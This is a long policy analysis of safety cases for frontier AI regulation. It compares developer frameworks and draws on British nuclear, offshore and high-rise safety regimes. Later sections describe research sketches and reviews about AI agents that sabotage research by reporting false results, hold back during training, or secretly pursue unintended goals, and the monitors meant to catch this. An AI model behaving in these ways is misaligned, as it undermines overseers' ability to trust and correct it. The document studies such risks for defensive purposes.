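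The developer also has to consider theft. DeepMind recommends a moderately high level of security for a model at its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. This shows that frameworks sometimes give arguments for their recommendations. A reviewer could reply that a more capable thief might steal the model and publish it, after which people with few resources could download it. DeepMind says that a leak could be highly damaging, so a safety case would need to explain why such a leak is unlikely enough.

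### What the companies now require in writing

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues could point to two companies whose frameworks had borrowed from the safety case method. Anthropic had introduced an "affirmative case", and DeepMind's first framework included a "safety case with red team validation" among its possible protections. Both companies have since changed their approach, in different directions.

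In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its predefined tests with an affirmative case, in which staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made the change because predefined tests might miss new risks, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic's policy later required another affirmative case, about models pursuing dangerous goals, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, and it published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway.

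Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The version in force since July 2026 still has thresholds, and it says that at each one a developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. But this is now a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic itself firmly commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover the evidence and safeguards for each model, the remaining risk, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk. The first report was more than 100 pages long.

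The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Outside review is required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. Anthropic therefore has to write more than it did in 2024, but it usually does not have to reach the conclusion that a safety case requires.

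Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 and has moved closer to a real safety case requirement. Under the April 2026 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case as part of the assessment of its remaining risk. DeepMind can release the model publicly only after an internal governance body has found that risk acceptable. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the rule also covers risky uses inside the company. If DeepMind learns something important after release, it has to submit a revised safety case to the same body.

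This resolves only some of the doubts about thresholds. DeepMind requires a safety case once a model has reached a critical level, so the safety case mainly has to show that the safeguards are good enough. A model below that level doesn't need one, although Buhl and colleagues want the developer to justify the threshold in that situation. DeepMind's reviewers also work for DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the update, describes it as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

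OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the April 2025 update to the first, the Preparedness Framework, set stronger requirements for showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI wrote the second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop being true. Both are important parts of a safety case. A reader of this documentation would know, for example, if the argument depended on nobody having found a lasting jailbreak.

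The table compares the three companies' main written requirements, using their thresholds for help with biological weapons.

| | Threshold | Written justification | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | A risk report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case for a model that reaches the threshold | An internal governance body |
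| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | A document on why the risk is acceptable and when that may change | OpenAI, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI's requirements may soon become stricter. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and so needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to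 predict.

The guidelines are fairly demanding. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the safety argument, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the argument in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI had begun to adopt these practices but was still working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines would address a weakness that Feakins and colleagues had criticised, because the safety argument would begin before the model was finished, but everyone with a veto would still be an OpenAI employee.

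Researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks and found many parts missing or vague. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises that work. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among its competitors would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall does not depend on new science. The researchers also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A safety case could make it much clearer how a company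 applied its commitments to one model, but readers still could not tell whether the company had broken a commitment that was never clearly defined.

### Arguing past a firm commitment

A critic might say that safety cases would make this vagueness worse. Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise not to release a model without four specific safeguards. If the company instead promises not to release the model without a strong argument that it is safe, the company decides what counts as strong. A capable team with a launch date to meet can find an argument for almost anything, and a more flexible framework makes this easier.

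Anthropic's history seems to support the critic. In 2023 the company promised to pause if it lacked the safeguards, and in 2026 it withdrew the unconditional promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the withdrawal broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic also replaced its lists of required controls for future models, which it had come to regard as "overly rigid", with a description of the argument a developer should make.

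But Anthropic made these changes at different times. It moved towards outcome-based wording in October 2024, when it replaced detailed safeguards with the standards they had to meet. It still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated that promise. The outcome-based wording and the firm commitment coexisted for sixteen months. When Anthropic gave up the commitment, it mainly argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. That argument would apply equally to a company whose policy listed four safeguards.

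A precise promise is also less binding if the company can rewrite it. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that could help with biological weapons, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but theft could be less likely than a jailbreak and still be likely. In a safety case, Anthropic would have had to state how likely theft was.

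In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated AI research. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and that the threshold had been hard to define. The new definition may be better, but a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should have to persuade someone else that the change is justified.

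Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI requires when training its most capable models with reinforcement learning adds about 20% to the computing power needed. A company that has to spend this much more once a model crosses a capability threshold has a strong financial incentive to find that the model is just below it. It can do that by choosing a test that is unlikely to put the model over the threshold, if the rule is precise, or by writing a generous argument, if the rule is flexible.

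The objection therefore applies to frameworks that let a company judge its own argument, but it doesn't show that outcome-based promises have to be weak. A framework could fix the objective and the consequence of failure, and leave only the choice of safeguards to the developer. The developer would promise not to release a model that crosses the threshold until an outside reviewer accepts that its safeguards meet the objective. It would also promise to apply the thresholds in force when training began, unless the reviewer agreed to a change. This could be stricter than requiring a list of four safeguards, because installing all four would not be enough if an attacker could still get through.

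The objective would also have to rule out the argument that a model is acceptable because it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When DeepMind judges whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little danger. Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the total risk, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if that argument plays a major part in the decision. Each company may be correct about its own model, but if five companies argue this way, each can cite the other four and none has to fix its safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each developer to show that its model would be safe enough even if no similar model were available.

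## Matching the effort of proof to the risk

Showing that a model is safe enough can take a great deal of testing and argument, and most AI models are too harmless to justify it. Proponents of goal-based regulation therefore want the depth of the argument, evidence and review to rise with how much harm a system could do and how uncertain people are about it. The safety case for a model that translates menus might need only a page, while one for a model that can break into industrial software might need hundreds, with outside specialists to check them.

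The amount of evidence a developer must produce should depend on uncertainty as well as potential harm. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million for each of two models, but they have watched one in use for three years and have never seen anything like the other. The estimate for the unfamiliar model could easily be wrong by a large factor, so its developer should have to produce more evidence.

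The proof a company must provide should depend on the risk, not on the company's size. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds companies of every size to the same standard and ignores whether they can afford a safety measure, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors. On this approach, a start-up with 30 staff and a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would have to provide as much proof as Google would for the same model, while Google would have to provide very little for a model that sorts holiday photographs.

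### The three British bands

In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a scheme for deciding which risks society should tolerate, and HSE still relies on it. The scheme has three bands:

- An unacceptable risk is too high even by the standards of people in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and offshore fishing.
- A tolerable risk is one that society will live with in return for some benefit.
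- A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to crossing the road or taking a train.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the risk boundaries for the British nuclear industry. A member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Companies must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) in all three bands, although engineers often label only the middle one "ALARP". ONR points out that a company can have done everything reasonably practicable and still be running an unacceptable risk, while a company with a broadly acceptable risk may not yet have met the duty. The bands mainly determine how closely the regulator looks. ONR wants urgent action on unacceptable risks and usually won't ask for further improvements to broadly acceptable ones.

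Bands based on the risk to one person would work badly for AI catastrophes. If an event has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 1,000 people somewhere in Britain, each resident's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 700 million. That is far inside the broadly acceptable band, but few people would consider the risk of the event itself broadly acceptable. ONR has nine numerical targets because it looks at risk from several perspectives. An AI regulator would need at least one target for the event as a whole, like the objective in GovAI's sketch of a safety case.

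### The gross-disproportion test

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must avert a risk unless the money, time and trouble needed to do so are in "gross disproportion" to it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

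Most companies never compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. They follow what regulators call relevant good practice, the measures that normally satisfy the law in similar circumstances. If a new technology has no such practice to follow, HSE wants the company to make the comparison from first principles. HSE also has to evaluate a safeguard before it counts as good practice, even if a few companies already use it. A company that has exceeded the accepted standard may return to it. A similar rule for AI would let a developer try an expensive safeguard without having to keep it forever.

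Where a company does use figures, it compares the cost of a measure with its benefits multiplied by a "disproportion factor", as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document summarising HSE's view, explains. If the benefit consists of preventing deaths, the company must adopt the measure unless:

cost per year > F × (p₀ − p₁) × N × V

Here F is the disproportion factor, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities of the accident without and with the measure, N is the number of people the accident would kill, and V is the value of preventing one death.

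For V, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. This is an average for deaths at work, so it is only a rough guide for a catastrophe. HSE has no formula for F and judges each case separately, but both regulators cite the same rules of thumb from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for high ones.

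Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance that an AI system causes 1,000 deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. This would save 0.09 expected lives a year, worth about £204,000. With a factor of 10, the developer must install the safeguard unless it costs more than about £2.04 million a year. With a factor of 2, the limit is about £408,000 a year.

The £2 million limit is for an event that would kill 1,000 people, which is fairly few for a catastrophe. If the event would kill a million people, the limit rises to about £2 billion a year. ONR also normally counts clean-up and wider economic harm when an accident affects people outside the site. If the 1,000-death event would do £10 billion of damage, preventing that damage is worth another £900,000 a year before applying the factor, which is over four times the value of the lives.

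### When nobody knows the probability

Someone has to estimate the probabilities, and Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as "highly unreliable". Suppose the experts in the example can say only that the yearly chance without the safeguard is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the table, the safeguard is assumed to remove nine-tenths of the risk in each case.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected lives saved per year | Cost limit with a factor of 2 | Cost limit with a factor of 10 |
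|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | £4.1 million | £20.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | £408,000 | £2.04 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 | £41,000 | £204,000 |

The cost limit therefore varies by more than a factor of 100, because the disproportion factor is also higher for higher risks. A pessimist who uses a factor of 10 gets a limit of £20.4 million, while an optimist who uses a factor of 2 gets £41,000, about 500 times less. A developer could get almost any limit it wanted by choosing which experts to consult.

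The developer should not use the middle row either. If the three probabilities are equally likely, the safeguard saves 0.333 lives a year on average, and the worst case accounts for most of that average. With a factor of 10, the limit is £7.5 million, nearly four times the figure in the middle row. Not knowing the risk is therefore a reason to spend more on safety than the middle estimate would justify.

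HSE recommends sensitivity analysis, in which a company varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. This also helps to decide how much proof to ask for. If the safeguard costs £10,000 a year, the developer should install it under any of these assumptions, so nobody needs to argue about the probability. If it costs £10 million, the answer depends on whether the chance is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and months of work to establish which could be worthwhile.

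Cost-benefit analysis has a more serious problem for AI, because ONR lets a company count lost profit as part of the cost of a measure. If a safeguard delayed the release of a model that would earn £10 million a week by one week, the delay alone could cost nearly five times the £2.04 million limit. The more profitable the model, the easier it would be to call a delay disproportionate. A reviewer could reply that the developer will earn some of that money later, but an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost is better protection. ONR has such a limit, since it does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for intolerable risks or as the whole of an argument. An AI law that adopted ALARP without one would let developers cite cost to avoid solving the hardest safety problems.

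### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

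Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because people care about harm rather than capability itself. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a company under pressure to stay below the limit might produce artificially low estimates, and it could do so without lying when the probabilities are as uncertain as those in the example.

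They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then estimates what capability a model would need to exceed that level, and makes that capability the threshold. Decisions about a particular model depend mainly on this capability threshold, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

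This seems right for now, although it does not remove the uncertainty. If the estimate behind a capability threshold is wrong by a factor of 100, the threshold will be in the wrong place for every model. But experts can examine that one estimate carefully, instead of each developer making a new one shortly before a launch. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because setting them requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain.

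### Full, short and reused cases

British law already requires more proof from some companies than from others. Most employers have general duties and don't need permission to operate. Some high-risk activities have specific legal requirements, and a few need HSE's consent before they begin.

A regulator could sort AI models in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the amount of computation in training as an initial filter, because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. Models above a set amount would be tested for dangerous abilities. Only those that reached a capability threshold, or came too close for the tests to rule it out, would need a full safety case with outside review. For the other tested models, a few pages explaining the results might be enough.

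Developers also update their models often, and writing a full case for each update would waste effort. One solution is the margin for improvement in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, since the developer writes a new case only when the system exceeds it. For updates within the margin, the developer could submit a short note listing the claims that the update affects and any new evidence for them. A change to the model's tone might affect no claims, while giving the model control of a web browser might affect a dozen, even without further training. The amount of extra computation is therefore a poor measure of how much proof an update needs. The note should also compare the model with the one in the last full case, not just with the previous version, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

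Nuclear regulation has a precedent for reusing a whole safety case. When a company builds several reactors to one design, ONR generally lets it use the previous plant as a template without reopening arguments it has already justified. The company must still show that the overall risk is low, and take account of differences between the sites and anything learned from building and running the earlier plant.

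AI developers could borrow this procedure, but less of the evidence would carry over. Reactors built from the same drawings behave in much the same way, whereas models trained by the same method may not, especially if one is larger. Engineers also have no drawing to compare with the finished model. A developer could reasonably reuse the structure of its argument, its list of threats and its evidence about office security, but it should repeat the tests of what the new model can do.

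### Whether the cost is worth bearing

Buhl and colleagues distinguish two costs of writing safety cases. One is managing risk well enough to have something to report, which should be a small cost for a company that already keeps its public commitments. The other is keeping records and turning them into an argument, a cost that templates and shared standards can reduce. They conclude that the benefits justify these costs for the highest-risk systems, and list conditions that make them easier to justify. Three of these conditions concern cost, and the first is much clearer in 2026 than when they wrote.

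In 2024 Buhl and colleagues called high risk from frontier AI only "possible", because experts disagreed and nobody could rule out serious danger from future systems. The break-in at Hugging Face and the "Critical" cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's Astra model have since suggested that the risk of cyber-attacks is high. The evidence is more mixed for models pursuing harmful goals of their own, since METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

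Buhl and colleagues thought it likely that there would be few frontier AI developers, because the work takes so much computing power, money and expertise, but they were unsure whether this would last. The number still seems small, since METR found only twelve companies with published safety policies, and not all of them are at the frontier. The number of regulated developers would not stay small if the law covered every model above a fixed level of ability, because more companies reach any given level each year.

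Complying with safety case regulations cost the offshore oil industry £5 million to £6 million for each existing installation, in the prices of the time. Frontier developers can afford that, and some already pay for extra monitoring and long risk reports. Time and qualified reviewers are probably scarcer than money. A smaller company that reached the frontier would find the cost harder to bear. A government could help it with templates or access to testers, but should not accept a more dangerous model from it.

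The effort of proof may not stay proportionate to the risk, as happened in British nuclear regulation. In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to review the system. The taskforce found that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to ONR in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The taskforce's report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), attributes high costs and delays partly to risk aversion in a system that punishes failure. The taskforce wanted safety cases to become documents for the companies' own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval", as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

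An AI regulator would have the same incentive to ask for too much evidence, because people would blame it for a catastrophe but seldom for a useful model that arrived six months late. It could resist this incentive by saying in advance what a short safety case can leave out, and by committing to explain which claim any further evidence it requests would test.

The gross-disproportion test may change too. In 2011, a judge on the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law, according to Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government now plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. If Parliament chose a factor of 1, the developer in the example could refuse any safeguard costing more than £204,000 a year, instead of £2.04 million. However,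 Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

### Judging the risk before writing the case

A critic could object that matching effort to risk is circular. Deciding whether a model needs a full safety case requires knowing how dangerous it is, and finding that out is most of the work of a safety case.

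The objection is not decisive, because the regulator can decide what to ask for without an accurate estimate of each model's risk. It can use a cheap screening test that sends some harmless models for full review, provided that the test rarely clears a dangerous one. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, screening costs £200,000 per model and a full safety case costs £6 million. Full cases for all 20 would cost £120 million. If screening picks out five models, two of them unnecessarily, the total is £34 million, including screening for all 20.

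Under the gross-disproportion test with a factor of 10, the £86 million saving is worthwhile only if there is less than about a 1 in 260 chance that the screening clears a model which then causes a 1,000-death disaster that a full safety case would have prevented. That condition seems easy to meet for models well below the abilities of systems already in wide use. Nobody could be confident of meeting it for a model more capable than any before it, because the tests might miss an ability that no earlier model had.

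The critic is therefore right about the newest models. Their developers would have to do much of the work of a safety case just to show that one wasn't needed, so a regulator might as well require the full case from the start. A lighter category for models their developers believe are harmless would repeat OpenAI's mistake of underestimating its model before the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers would also have a financial reason to place their models in the lighter category, so they should not make that decision alone. The regulator could set the tests, see all the results, and choose a few lightly reviewed models at random each year for a full review. If one of them was more dangerous than its screening suggested, the regulator would know to make the tests stricter and could recall the other models that had passed them.

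## Learning by writing and reviewing early, imperfect cases

Random checks help only if the regulator's staff can recognise a weak safety case, and very few people have reviewed any safety case for a frontier model. Proponents want developers and regulators to start practising now. Eventually some developer will have a model that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed, and will want a decision on release within weeks. The people who write and review that safety case will probably do it badly if they have never done one before. Mistakes matter less on models that could not do much harm, so it makes sense to begin before anyone has settled on a method.

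In 2024, Buhl and colleagues recommended that developers write safety cases starting with the next generation of models. They advised against waiting for an agreed method, because writing safety cases would probably be essential to developing one.

### What developers and regulators learn

Writing an early safety case mostly teaches a developer about its own organisation. Suppose the case claims that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The developer can defend that claim a year later only if someone has measured the refusal rate in real use, kept the results, and warned whoever wrote the safety case if the rate fell. A company writing its first safety case may discover that nobody is responsible for doing this.

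Buhl and colleagues also want different people to write the case, review it and look for flaws in it. They suggest the "three lines" model from other industries, in which one group manages risks day to day, a second checks the first, and internal auditors check both. A company may have to try different reviewers to find out who can do the checking. An internal safety team knows the models well but is not very independent, while an ethics board is more independent but may have less time and less experience with the models.

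A regulator has to learn what to ask for, whom to hire and when to reject a case. Buhl and colleagues think reviewers ideally need expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, time to study each case in depth, access to the model, and the power to demand information. Governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to hire such reviewers. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts, so companies find out what is missing before they apply for a licence. An AI regulator could hardly give such guidance before reading a few cases itself.

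### The sketches at the UK AI Security Institute

The longest-running attempt to practise writing safety cases is a British government programme. In 2024 AISI announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would write "sketches", partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. Its researchers would have to guess many of the details, but they thought the sketches were worth writing because people can find flaws in a detailed guess more easily than in a general argument. For example, if a sketch relies on a red team failing to break the safeguards, the researchers have to specify whether the red team may keep trying new jailbreaks.

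AISI wanted to use the 2024 sketches to map the open problems and learn lessons that would still apply when the details changed. It did not expect the sketches to give much confidence that any system was safe. It also warned that experience with less capable models would be "helpful but insufficient", because many details would differ for more capable ones.

The cyber template was an early product of this work. A more ambitious one came from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an imaginary AI agent, slightly better than people at research, that works inside an AI company and could sabotage the research by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates between two AI systems, with rewards intended to make honesty the winning strategy. The safety case then needs four claims:

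- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
- The few errors that remain cannot cause a disaster, partly because the agent works in a sealed data centre that the developer regularly resets.

The first claim turned out to need evidence that nobody can yet supply. A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. The researchers did not know how to rule this out. The second claim fails if a debater can win with a false argument that is too complicated for anyone to refute. The researchers believed a new form of debate would prevent this, but only under an extra assumption. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

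The sketch therefore gives no assurance about any real system, but it turned the vague question of whether a model is trustworthy into problems that researchers can work on separately. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes AISI's alignment team using safety cases in this way.

Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's research director and then its chief scientist, explains in *Reflections on AISI* that the Institute later split its safety case team into several teams because the work turned out to differ greatly between risks. Developers agree on the threat of biological misuse and have safeguards that AISI can try to break. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is a plausible threat, and at first no developer had any protections to test, so researchers had to build imitation defences and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed real monitors.

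This suggests that the Institute found evidence scarcer than ways to organize it. Learning this in 2024 and 2025 was useful because a developer that starts with a real safety case in 2027 would otherwise have to learn it then.

### Trial runs by developers

Two developers have written safety cases, or something close to them, about real models. Anthropic called its 2025 report on sabotage a pilot. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In *Safety Cases Explained* (2025), Jan Wehner calls both "practice runs" and considers such runs essential for building know-how before anything depends on the result. Wehner has also described the companies as developing "institutional muscle". That is an outside observer's interpretation, not a promise by either company,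 and Wehner points out that the companies' commitments on safety cases are vague and that the companies can ignore them at any time.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes what outsiders learned about reviewing by examining DeepMind's case as strictly as if a decision to deploy the model depended on it. DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

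The reviewers doubted that a model would need so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. If an honest mistake can get past ordinary human oversight and do that much damage, a hostile model might do the same without exceptional skill. The reviewers also thought that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

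The reviewers also struggled with basic terms that DeepMind had left unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might have. A regulator that had run into these problems once could put questions about all three terms on a form. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before reviewing it further.

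They also learned which of their methods were worth the effort. Writing down doubts individually before discussing them helped prevent groupthink. Formally weighing how strongly each piece of evidence supported a claim made the two people who did it think harder, but the results were not directly useful.

### How many reviewers it would take

The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, to produce one round of comments on one danger. At that rate, a regulator that received ten full safety cases a year, each covering four dangers and needing two rounds of comments, would need 320 person-months a year, or about 27 full-time reviewers.

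Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with Irving, puts AISI's staff at about 200, of whom roughly 100 are technical experts. Reviewing would therefore occupy more than a quarter of the experts at a large AI institute, who already test models, study threats and advise ministers. A government could supply that many reviewers if it planned ahead, but it could not find them in the month before a dangerous model arrives.

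The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case, and experienced reviewers would be faster. But they had no confidential evidence to read and very little contact with the developer, both of which would take time in a real review. Working full time, the same team might finish a round in about three weeks instead of three months.

Numbers alone are not enough if a developer can confuse the reviewers. According to the same summary, Irving reported that people in debates found they could win by steering the discussion into confusing territory until the judge chose the wrong answer. A developer with a weak case and many technical appendices could do the same, perhaps unintentionally. Reviewers who have been lost in a safety case before are more likely to send a confusing one back and ask for a clearer version.

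### Britain's high-rise regulator

Britain's Building Safety Regulator has had to learn while making binding decisions. Parliament created it after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. It reviews safety cases for occupied high-rise blocks and decides whether each block gets a certificate. It must also approve plans for new high-rises and for major repairs to existing ones before work starts, which is closer to checking compliance with building regulations than to reviewing a safety case.

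The owners of 1,454 of the highest-risk blocks had prepared safety cases for the first round. By 2 July 2025 the regulator had decided on 170 and refused certificates to 125, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*. Inside Housing's *What is going on with building assessment certificates* reports that at least five blocks had serious problems that needed immediate action. Finding those problems helped the residents. The high failure rate also suggests that many owners either had unsafe buildings or did not yet know how to show that their buildings were safe.

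There are more figures on building plans, and the early ones are bad. In the regulator's first published figures, 69% of applications had been withdrawn or had failed for lack of detail or proof of compliance, according to Inside Housing's *Around 70% of BSR applications rejected for lack of legally required detail*. A House of Lords committee heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months, according to Tuahene (2025) in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*. The committee's chair still called the regulator a "necessary and welcome step", according to City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays ‘unacceptable’, say peers*.

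A shortage of specialists was part of the problem. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) shows that older applications for new buildings were held up by building inspectors in 27 cases, fire engineers in eight, and the applicants themselves in 11. The regulator hired more people and began sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms, while keeping oversight of the decisions. The median time from sending out one of these applications to deciding it was 12 to 14 weeks, according to the regulator's *Building control approval application data May 2026* (2026).

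Decisions became faster and approvals more common. In November 2025 the regulator took 44 weeks to decide on applications for repairs to existing blocks, and it approved 32% of them. A year later the median was 32 weeks and the approval rate 93%, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). The median approval for new buildings and conversions took 20 weeks. Delays continued, however. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported in October that the number of blocks waiting for work on dangerous cladding had risen by 12% since January.

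Some of the improvement in the approval rate may have come from applicants becoming better at showing that their plans are safe, which is what the regulator wanted, and some from reviewers under political pressure becoming easier to satisfy. Nobody can tell from the rate alone how much was learning, so an AI regulator should also have somebody re-examine a sample of its approvals.

Similar delays would be a serious problem for AI regulation. About two months separated the restricted release of Mythos Preview from the public release of a similar model, less time than a 20-week review would have taken. Delay can also make people less safe. Residents remained in blocks with dangerous cladding while the regulator considered plans to remove it, and an AI developer might similarly have to leave a weak safeguard in place while waiting for approval to change it. A regulator could avoid this by letting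 developers strengthen safeguards immediately and update the safety case afterwards.

### A staged path to binding decisions

Buhl and colleagues suggest how an AI regulator could gain practice before companies have to wait for its decisions. Their proposals together form three stages.

In the first stage, developers file safety cases but the regulator cannot yet stop a release. Some American states already require developers to file related information. In the second stage, a provisional body reviews the cases and gives advice that developers are free to ignore. The reviewer gets the power to make decisions only in the third stage. By then it should have hired experts, written guidance and set up an appeals process.

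Developers have little to lose in the early stages. A company that knows nobody can block its release may file a document that looks good but reveals little, and the regulator would then practise on cases unlike those it will have to judge later. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its comments, because a company would not want customers to read that it had failed to define its central claim.

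The move to binding decisions may also cause a rush to act before they begin. High-rise applications rose from 17 in July 2026 to 64 in September, just before a new levy on development took effect, and fell to six in October. If a government announced that binding review would start in January, developers would have a good reason to release models in December. The government could remove much of that incentive by also requiring safety cases for models already in use.

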